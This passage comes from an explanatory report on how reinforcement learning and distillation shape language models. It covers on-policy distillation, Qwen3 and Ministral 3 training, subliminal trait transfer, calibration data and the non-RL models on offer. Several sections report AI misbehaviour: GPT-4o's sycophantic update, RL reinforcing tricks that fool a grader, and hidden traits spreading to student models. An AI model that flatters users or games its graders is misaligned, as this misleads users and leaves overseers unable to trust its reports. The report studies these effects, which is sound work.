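When the teacher scores only the student's own tokens, the method is mathematically a form of RL with an unusual reward. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that it is equivalent to a policy gradient in the style of REINFORCE, a classic RL algorithm, with this reward for each token:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

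For the earlier question "What is 17 × 24?", suppose each possible answer is one token, and the student gives "408" and "398" a probability of 0.3 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.01. If the student writes "408", its reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If it writes "398", its reward is $\log \tfrac{1}{30} \approx -3.4$. No script checks the multiplication, so if the teacher had favoured "398", the student would have learned the wrong answer.

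The main difference from RLVR is that the scores encode "local teacher preference rather than verified trajectory outcomes", in the words of *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The usual implementation also gives each token credit only for its own match with the teacher, not for its effect on later text. RLVR can reinforce an odd first step because it led to the right answer thirty lines later, but on-policy distillation reinforces that step only if the teacher gives it a high probability. However, the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score per answer. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the method's need for fewer samples than outcome-only RL to this feedback and to training on the student's own text.

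If the teacher went through RLHF, the connection is closer still. The RLHF objective has an exact solution $\pi^*$, the formula from which DPO starts. With $\pi^*$ as the teacher, the reverse divergence over whole answers works out as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

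The expression in the large parentheses is the RLHF objective, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the student. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the teacher's RLHF objective, even though training the student doesn't use the reward model. In practice this is only approximately true, because real teachers don't reach the exact solution and the usual implementation leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

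On-policy distillation scores a model on answers it has just generated, so it meets the definition of RL used so far. It still deserves a separate name, as DPO does, because the score does not directly measure whether an answer was correct or whether anyone liked it.

### Qwen3: RL on the flagships, distillation for the rest

Alibaba used two of these methods for its six smaller Qwen3 models. It first fine-tuned them on answers that larger models had written in both thinking and non-thinking mode. Then each smaller model wrote its own answers in one of the two modes, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the loss as a KL divergence but doesn't specify the direction.

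Alibaba also tested whether RL on the small model would have worked better. Starting from the same checkpoint of Qwen3-8B, it ran RL in one experiment and on-policy distillation in the other, using only mathematics and coding problems:

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating written answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| The same, plus RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
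| The same, plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL in a tenth of the computing time. The figures leave out the RL used to train the teacher, but Alibaba had to do that only once and could use the result for six students. Because distillation saves so much computing, the cheapest models in a family are the most likely to have had no outcome-based RL themselves.

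Alibaba argues that distillation also widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while RL left both unchanged. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each increase is one extra problem.

### Ministral 3 and DeepSeek-V3: distillation and RL together

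Mistral released Ministral 3 in December 2025 with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each size available as a base, an instruct and a reasoning model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says the instruct models often produce "an order of magnitude fewer tokens" than comparable models. Because they are small, cheap and brief, they might seem to have been trained without RL.

Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by shrinking Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company removed the less important layers, narrowed the rest, and trained the resulting 14-billion-parameter model to match Mistral Small 3.1's token probabilities. It then repeated the process to get the 8-billion and 3-billion models. The training used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Training only to match the probabilities worked better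 than also training on ordinary next-token prediction. So even the Ministral *base* models learned from another model's predictions about each passage, rather than directly from the token that came next.

How much RL those base models could have inherited depends on which version of Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher. In a trial with the 3-billion-parameter model, Mistral found that using a post-trained teacher instead of a base one improved the student's mathematics and coding but barely changed its factual knowledge. Mistral says it pruned the base version, but does not state plainly which version taught the released models. The 3-billion-parameter base model scores 60.1 on MATH, compared with 55.8 for the 24-billion-parameter teacher. Either a post-trained teacher or better training data could explain the higher score.

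In any case, Mistral trained the instruct models with RL too. After supervised fine-tuning, it used online DPO with a reward model as the judge. It trained the reasoning models with GRPO as well as online DPO.

Mistral's experiments offer some direct evidence that a student can inherit some of the benefit of its teacher's preference tuning through imitation. For the SFT stage, the company compared two internal versions of its larger Mistral Medium 3 as teachers, one trained only with SFT and one that had also been preference-tuned. The preference-tuned teacher always produced a substantially better student, and the advantage persisted after the student's own preference tuning.

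Reasoning habits carried over in the same way. When Mistral added long reasoning traces to the SFT data for the instruct models, their science and mathematics scores rose, but their visible answers also began to include backtracking and internal monologue. Mistral considered this unnatural for a general chat model.

Mistral AI's EU training summary for the 8-billion-parameter model, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral 3 depends on. It also lists Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3, internal models and outside suppliers as sources of synthetic data. Because the summary covers the base, instruct and reasoning models together, it does not show how much of the synthetic data went into the base model.

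DeepSeek-V3 also combines distillation with its own RL. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes transferring verification and reflection patterns from an R1-series model into V3, while controlling the style and length of V3's answers. V3's reasoning improved notably.

### Long reasoning traces from SFT alone

Distillation can also produce a model that thinks at length without any RL of its own. DeepSeek made such models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on about 800,000 examples it had curated with R1. It ran no RL on these models, and it reported that they outperformed small models it had trained directly with RL.

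Microsoft did something similar with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). Its researchers collected more than 1.4 million prompts, chosen at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini write the reasoning and answers, then fine-tuned Phi-4 on them. The result, Phi-4-reasoning, writes detailed reasoning traces and scored more than 50 percentage points higher than Phi-4 on the 2025 AIME.

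Microsoft then trained a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with a short phase of RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems. This version is more accurate at mathematics and uses about 1.5 times as many tokens. RL made the model's traces longer, but imitation alone had already taught it to write long ones.

### Subliminal learning

A student model picks up what is visible in its teacher's answers. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that it may sometimes pick up the teacher's other traits too, even when a developer tries to copy only a skill by, for example, training on carefully filtered mathematics solutions.

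Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without giving it the instruction about owls. The student often came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with code and written reasoning.

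Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the student and teacher shared a starting model. They also proved a theorem about this case, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises: one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A rough version of the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights. When $\delta$ is small, the loss for imitating the teacher is approximately, up to a constant,

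$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)^{\top} F\, (\theta - \theta_0 - \delta),$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's predictions on the training prompts respond to changes in its weights. A gradient step of size $\eta$ from $\theta_0$ changes the student's weights by $\eta F\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^{\top}(\eta F \delta) = \eta\, \delta^{\top}F\delta \ge 0,$$

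because $F$ has no negative eigenvalues. Different prompts give a different $F$, but the overlap is never negative. This is how lists of numbers can carry information about owls. The argument does not guarantee that the student will show the trait, and it breaks down if the two models start from unrelated weights.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector, which is also what researchers used to bring out thinking behaviour in Qwen3. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning produces a similar shift in the student. Reversing the shift removed more than half of the student's acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely transfers between them.

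Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect disappeared in their tests when they trained the whole model. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with no system prompt, close to the 9% measured before fine-tuning.

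*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that LoRA is responsible. It found that students acquire the trait more strongly when training is more constrained, whether by a smaller LoRA addition, a penalty on changes to the weights or a larger number of distinct examples. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning could also transfer the trait with orders of magnitude more data. Commercial distillation often uses far more than 25,800 examples, so it is not very reassuring that small full fine-tuning runs failed to transfer the trait.

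Sharing a starting model helps a student pick up its teacher's traits, but it isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small base models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. When student and teacher started from the same model, 97% of runs ended with a stronger preference for that animal than any control run, and the median increase among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both initial weights and the order of pretraining data, 19% of runs beat every control run, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

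The same team found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text itself. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for bears and related words. Much of this may be easier to explain than the numbers experiment, because the student is still trained on the probability the teacher gives to "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

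Traits can also last for several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's outputs and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later models.

In these experiments, the teachers acquired simple preferences, mostly for animals, through instructions, steering or fine-tuning. No one has yet shown that a disposition created by RL would spread through unrelated data in the same way. Ministral 3 began as a cut-down copy of its teacher, and DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so subliminal transfer is plausible in both families. Any such transfer between o3-mini and Phi-4 is probably weak because they come from different companies. But Phi-4-reasoning trained on o3-mini's full answers, so it could learn many of o3-mini's habits directly from their content.

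### Is such a student a non-RL model?

A student model that only imitates written answers is a non-RL model if we classify it by training procedure, provided that it had no RL before. DeepSeek did not reward its R1 distillations for getting answers right. This matters for safety because a model in RL can find a trick that fools its grader and have training reinforce it, which can't happen when a student only imitates. The R1 distillations could even be called predictors, since they learned to predict what R1 would write.

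The student differs from a base model in where its behaviour comes from. A base model learns to continue text by millions of authors, most of them human, while the student learns to write like one particular RL-trained model. If DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for something else, the distilled models would behave differently too, even if their own training procedure were unchanged. And if RL had taught R1 to impress graders rather than to be right, its answers would contain examples of this for the students to copy.

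The disagreement is partly about what imitation copies. A student might acquire something like its teacher's goals, or only the behaviour those goals produced on the training prompts. In the second case, student and teacher could act differently in new situations. Benchmark scores cannot show which has happened. Subliminal learning is some reason to expect the student to acquire more than the visible behaviour, mainly when the two models share a starting point.

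The fairest description is that the small model had no RL of its own but was trained on the output of a model that did. The second fact matters more to someone looking for a predictor, because the student's output differs from ordinary human text in many of the same ways as its teacher's. Qwen3's smaller models are even further from being predictors, because their teachers also scored the answers the smaller models wrote.

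### Synthetic text in pretraining

The same problem now affects base models. Alibaba used several Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not specify whether these were base or post-trained models, but post-trained models are well suited to writing such material on request. Microsoft also pretrained Phi-4 on large synthetic datasets.

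A developer can train on such text unintentionally. DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include synthetic data. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

A base model pretrained on recent web pages has probably learned something from RL-trained models, even if its developer stopped before any post-training. It inherits much less than a distilled chat model does, because machine-written answers are one kind of text among many in its training data, and it can learn to produce them only in contexts that call for them. To avoid this inheritance, a developer would have to use text from before chatbots became common or find a reliable way to filter out chatbot-written text.

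## Does reinforcement learning change answers given without reasoning, and by how much?

RL can change a model's answers considerably even when the model writes no reasoning trace. How much they change depends on what the developer rewards and what is being measured. RL may barely change a model's knowledge while greatly changing its confidence and its readiness to agree with people.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

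GPT-4o was an OpenAI chat model with no thinking mode. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they seemed to want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

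OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made each update. It fine-tuned a pretrained model on good answers written by people or by existing models, then ran RL with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

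An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the frank answer earns $1 - 0.6w$ and the flattering one earns $0.7 + 0.2w$. The flattering answer earns more when $w$ exceeds 0.375. Raising the share from 35% to 40% is therefore a small change to the reward, but it makes RL push the model toward flattering answers instead of frank ones.

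The episode shows that the choice of rewards can change the character of a model that answers without reasoning first, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Both versions of GPT-4o had also been through RL, so the comparison is between two sets of rewards, not between RL and no RL.

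### Goblins outside the "Nerdy" setting

Hybrid models also raise the question of whether a reward given in one setting affects answers in another. OpenAI found an example in its later models, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy". During RL, one reward encouraged the personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task.

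The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its prompt, which asked for playful language, explains part of the difference. However, OpenAI also tracked the words during training. As they became more common in answers with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it, even though the reward applied only to answers with the prompt.

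Supervised fine-tuning then helped spread the habit. OpenAI used answers from RL-trained models as fine-tuning examples for later models, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in that data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

xAI has not disclosed whether it scored Grok 4 Fast's quick answers during RL. Even if it scored only answers that followed a reasoning trace, the quick answers could still have changed. OpenAI's evidence involves a personality prompt rather than a thinking switch, but the thinking leakage experiments on Qwen3 also found that habits from one of a model's modes can carry over to the other during training.

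### Calibration before and after post-training

Flattery and goblins are hard to compare across models. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is easier to measure, and it matters more for a predictor. If a model is calibrated, then among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence $c_m$ with its accuracy $a_m$, and average the gaps:

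$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $m$. Zero is perfect.

Pretraining can reasonably be expected to produce calibrated models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the pretraining loss, and a long training run should result in improvements this simple.

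A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose a model thinks that answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and it gives A with probability $s$. Its expected reward is

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. The model does best by always answering A, so its probabilities no longer express its uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which also favours confident guessing.

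The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison of the model before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, so the models could not reason first.

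| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.062 to 0.220. When the post-trained models were given the same plain prompt as the base models, their average was already 0.193, so most of the increase came from the change in weights and the rest from the chat format.

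These figures measure the effect of all post-training, including SFT. The original Qwen3 models of these two sizes also learned mainly by distillation, so RL on the models themselves may explain none of the change in their rows. Two other experiments separate the stages better. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it trained with SFT, and that same version after DPO. Only the DPO version was badly calibrated. The SFT version, trained with the same kind of loss as the base model, stayed much closer to the base model's calibration.

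In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of RL on verifiable tasks by training Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with GRPO on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. RL made the overconfidence worse, but most of it was there before this training began, in a model that had already learned from RL-trained teachers. The test has only 30 problems, and the team ran each one eight times.

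Post-training can also make a model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A model that predicts text would tend to repeat the proverb because people write it so often. The RLHF version is better for getting correct answers, but the base model's probabilities are a better guide to how likely each answer is.

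### The case that RL changes little

A serious argument for giving these changes less weight is that an RL-trained model remains close to the model it started from. The GPT-4 report offers some support. The base model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%, so RLHF seems to have added almost no knowledge.

The argument becomes more precise with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the formula from which DPO starts. With $p_0$ for the starting model's probabilities and $\beta$ again for the strength of the KL penalty, it is

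$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acts as the evidence. On this reading, RLHF updates a predictor as if on the information that the text will score well, rather than replacing it with something that pursues reward.

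Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves much of the model's original variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* draws on the same result and notes that a strong penalty means a modest update.

Measurements of the weights seem to support the same conclusion. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were effectively unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They define RL broadly enough to include DPO, but the pattern also held for methods that sample fresh answers. When they trained only the parameters that had changed in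 a full run, they got almost the same model. They suggest that RL changes few weights mainly because the model learns from text close to what it would have written anyway.

### How a small update can reverse an answer

The formula is correct, but it does not imply that answers stay the same. Suppose somebody asks whether a publisher will accept their first novel. The starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.90, and let us say that these are good forecasts. The people who rate answers like encouragement, so "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other gives the new odds:

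$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times e^{(1-0)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.25$, the last factor is $e^4 \approx 54.6$. The odds go from 1 to 9 against "yes" to about 6 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of 0.86. The result for other penalties is as follows:

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
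| No RL | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The publishing market is the same in every row. A Bayesian update on evidence about the novel would have improved the forecast, but the reward is evidence only about what raters like. The number was once an estimate of how likely acceptance is, but it now mostly reflects a preference for one of the answers.

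This is still a small change by the usual measure, average divergence per token. If a 300-token reply differs from the starting model's only in this one choice, the divergence of 1.58 nats averages about 0.005 nats per token. Nearly all the wording, grammar and factual knowledge would stay the same. Exam scores would probably not show the difference either, since the same answers earn marks before and after.

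Developers may also use much weaker penalties than the example does. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) began with $\beta = 0.005$ when they trained a forecasting model with GRPO in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. At that value, a difference in reward of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The theoretical optimum is then close to what it would be with no penalty, and a model stays near its starting point mainly because training takes small steps and stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. The finished model may therefore fall well short of the optimum that the formula describes.

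The evidence from the weights has a similar gap, because the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how differently a model behaves. R1-Zero kept 86% of the parameters of DeepSeek-V3's base model effectively unchanged. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so the other 14% is about 94 billion, and changing those was enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over nearly every layer and did not reduce to a few simple directions, since the matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

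### RL that rewards honest probabilities

In the novel example, the reward favoured one answer regardless of whether it was true. A developer could instead reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a model states a probability $p$ that an event will happen, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The reward is minus the Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected reward is

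$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[-(p-y)^2\big] &= -q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 \\
&= -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is highest only when $p = q$, so only an honest forecast gets the best average score. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, 0.5 scores −0.25 and 1.0 scores −0.30. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper, and the logarithmic loss used in pretraining is another example.

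Turtel and colleagues tried this on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Their starting model had 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating R1. They trained it on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, showing it news headlines from before each forecast date and using each question only once. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, where lower numbers are better:

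| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After RL, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

RL improved both accuracy and calibration here, whereas in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a reward for correct answers alone made Qwen3-8B more accurate but worse calibrated. The table somewhat overstates the improvement from RL, because combining several forecasts tends to help by itself. A model trained on the real questions alone scored 0.199. The market was still much better than any of the models. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model matching larger ones "suggests, but does not establish" that a good reward can partly make up for size. The model reasoned before each forecast, so the experiment does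 not directly test answers given without reasoning, although the proof applies to any stated probability.

A proper reward does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, because the RL method can distort it. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. When the team stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) used a different proper reward and also traced the problem to this division. GRPO produced highly overconfident forecasts, while two RL methods without the division produced well-calibrated ones.

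A group of two forecasts shows why. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 0.9 once and 1.0 once. If the event happens, the Brier reward favours the certain forecast by 0.01. If it doesn't, the reward favours the honest forecast by 0.19. On average, certainty loses:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.19 = -0.01.$$

But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better of two forecasts an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. The certain forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, an average of +0.8, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the reward itself favours honest forecasts.

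*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to search the web for evidence and then forecast, with the Brier score as its reward. The ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, which the team presents as beating the frontier. But both models did slightly worse than a forecaster that always answers 50%, which would score 0.25. The questions were hard because the team had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain. The result is evidence that RL can improve calibration, but much weaker evidence that it produced a useful forecaster.

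Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model gives an answer together with its confidence $q$, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus a penalty for misplaced confidence. With the Brier score as the penalty and a chance $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$a - \big[(q-a)^2 + a(1-a)\big] = a^2 - (q-a)^2.$$

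When a reward combines accuracy and calibration, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence in it. In practice, Ma and colleagues found that models trained with two such methods lost some accuracy. They got better results by applying one reward to the tokens of the solution and another to the tokens that state the confidence. This cut Qwen3-8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) on five mathematics tests from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO.

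Knowing that a model was trained with RL is therefore not enough to tell whether its probabilities are well calibrated. For forecasting, what the training rewarded matters at least as much. None of the published recipes for chat models covered so far lists a proper scoring rule among its main rewards, so buyers of those models cannot count on this benefit.

### Can an outsider detect past RL?

RL changes a model's behaviour, so an outsider might hope to detect it by testing a product whose developer won't describe the training. The most obvious sign is poor calibration, which can be measured even if a company hides token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests with various models and prompts, nearly all the base models that answered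 directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

A threshold on calibration error would still misclassify some models. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.080 with a plain prompt, lower than the 0.103 of the base version of Gemma 3 27B. Each post-trained model was worse calibrated than its own base model, but an outsider testing a closed product has no base model to compare it with.

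The way a model is questioned also affects the result. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become miscalibrated on mathematics problems when they reason step by step. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. For GPT-5.2, the difference was between 8 and 22 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for its confidence.

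Good calibration does not rule out RL either, since a developer may have used a proper scoring rule as the reward. But improved calibration does not show that RL was responsible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a special round of supervised fine-tuning alone reduced a model's expected calibration error from 34 to 14 percentage points on tasks like those in its training.

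Other signs of RL have similar weaknesses. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF-trained Llama 2 Chat changed its answers more than its base model did when the researchers rephrased a question. This comparison also requires a known base model, and the paper attributes the effect to post-training in general. A verbal habit such as mentioning goblins can show that RL occurred somewhere in a model's ancestry, but a student model trained to imitate a teacher with that habit would have it too, without any RL of its own.

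Sycophancy is easy to miss, even for the developer. OpenAI's automated tests of the April 2025 update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. Unlike an outsider, OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and had the previous version for comparison.

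Even a fairly good test would add little in the case of commercial chat models. Suppose, for illustration, that a test flags 90% of models that had RL and 20% of those that did not, and that 95% of commercial chat models had RL. If the test flags a product, the probability that it had RL rises from 95% to about 99%. If the test does not flag it, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.70.$$

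A clean result would justify asking the developer more questions, but not concluding that the model was trained without RL.

Comparing a model's weights before and after a training stage can suggest whether the stage used RL, since RL leaves most weights unchanged and SFT usually does not. This evidence is not conclusive, because Mukherjee and colleagues also found few changed weights after one form of SFT, in which a model imitates a selection of its own best answers. The comparison also requires both sets of weights. Ai2 released the checkpoints needed for Tülu 3, but OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have released none for their fast tiers.

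## Has anyone offered a language model trained without reinforcement learning?

Yes. OpenAI sold one in 2020, Mistral sold a fast chat model of this kind in 2025, and other developers have released some as free downloads. They differ a lot in how much they help somebody who hopes to sell a predictor. A full precedent for a predictor-only product would pass four tests:

1. RL: the developer used no RL at any stage of the model's own training.
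2. Inheritance: the developer did not train it on the outputs of an RL-trained model.
3. Capability: it was close to the best models of its time.
4. Offer: customers could use it, and the seller presented it as a predictor, not as an assistant or as material for further training.

The RL test uses the narrow definition, so a model trained with DPO can still pass, though the DPO is worth mentioning. The inheritance test covers only text that a developer chose to train on, because almost no recently pretrained model would pass if stray chatbot answers on web pages counted. Capability matters because a company risks little by selling a weak model that few people want. What the model is offered as matters because buying an assistant doesn't show that someone wants a predictor.

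### GPT-3

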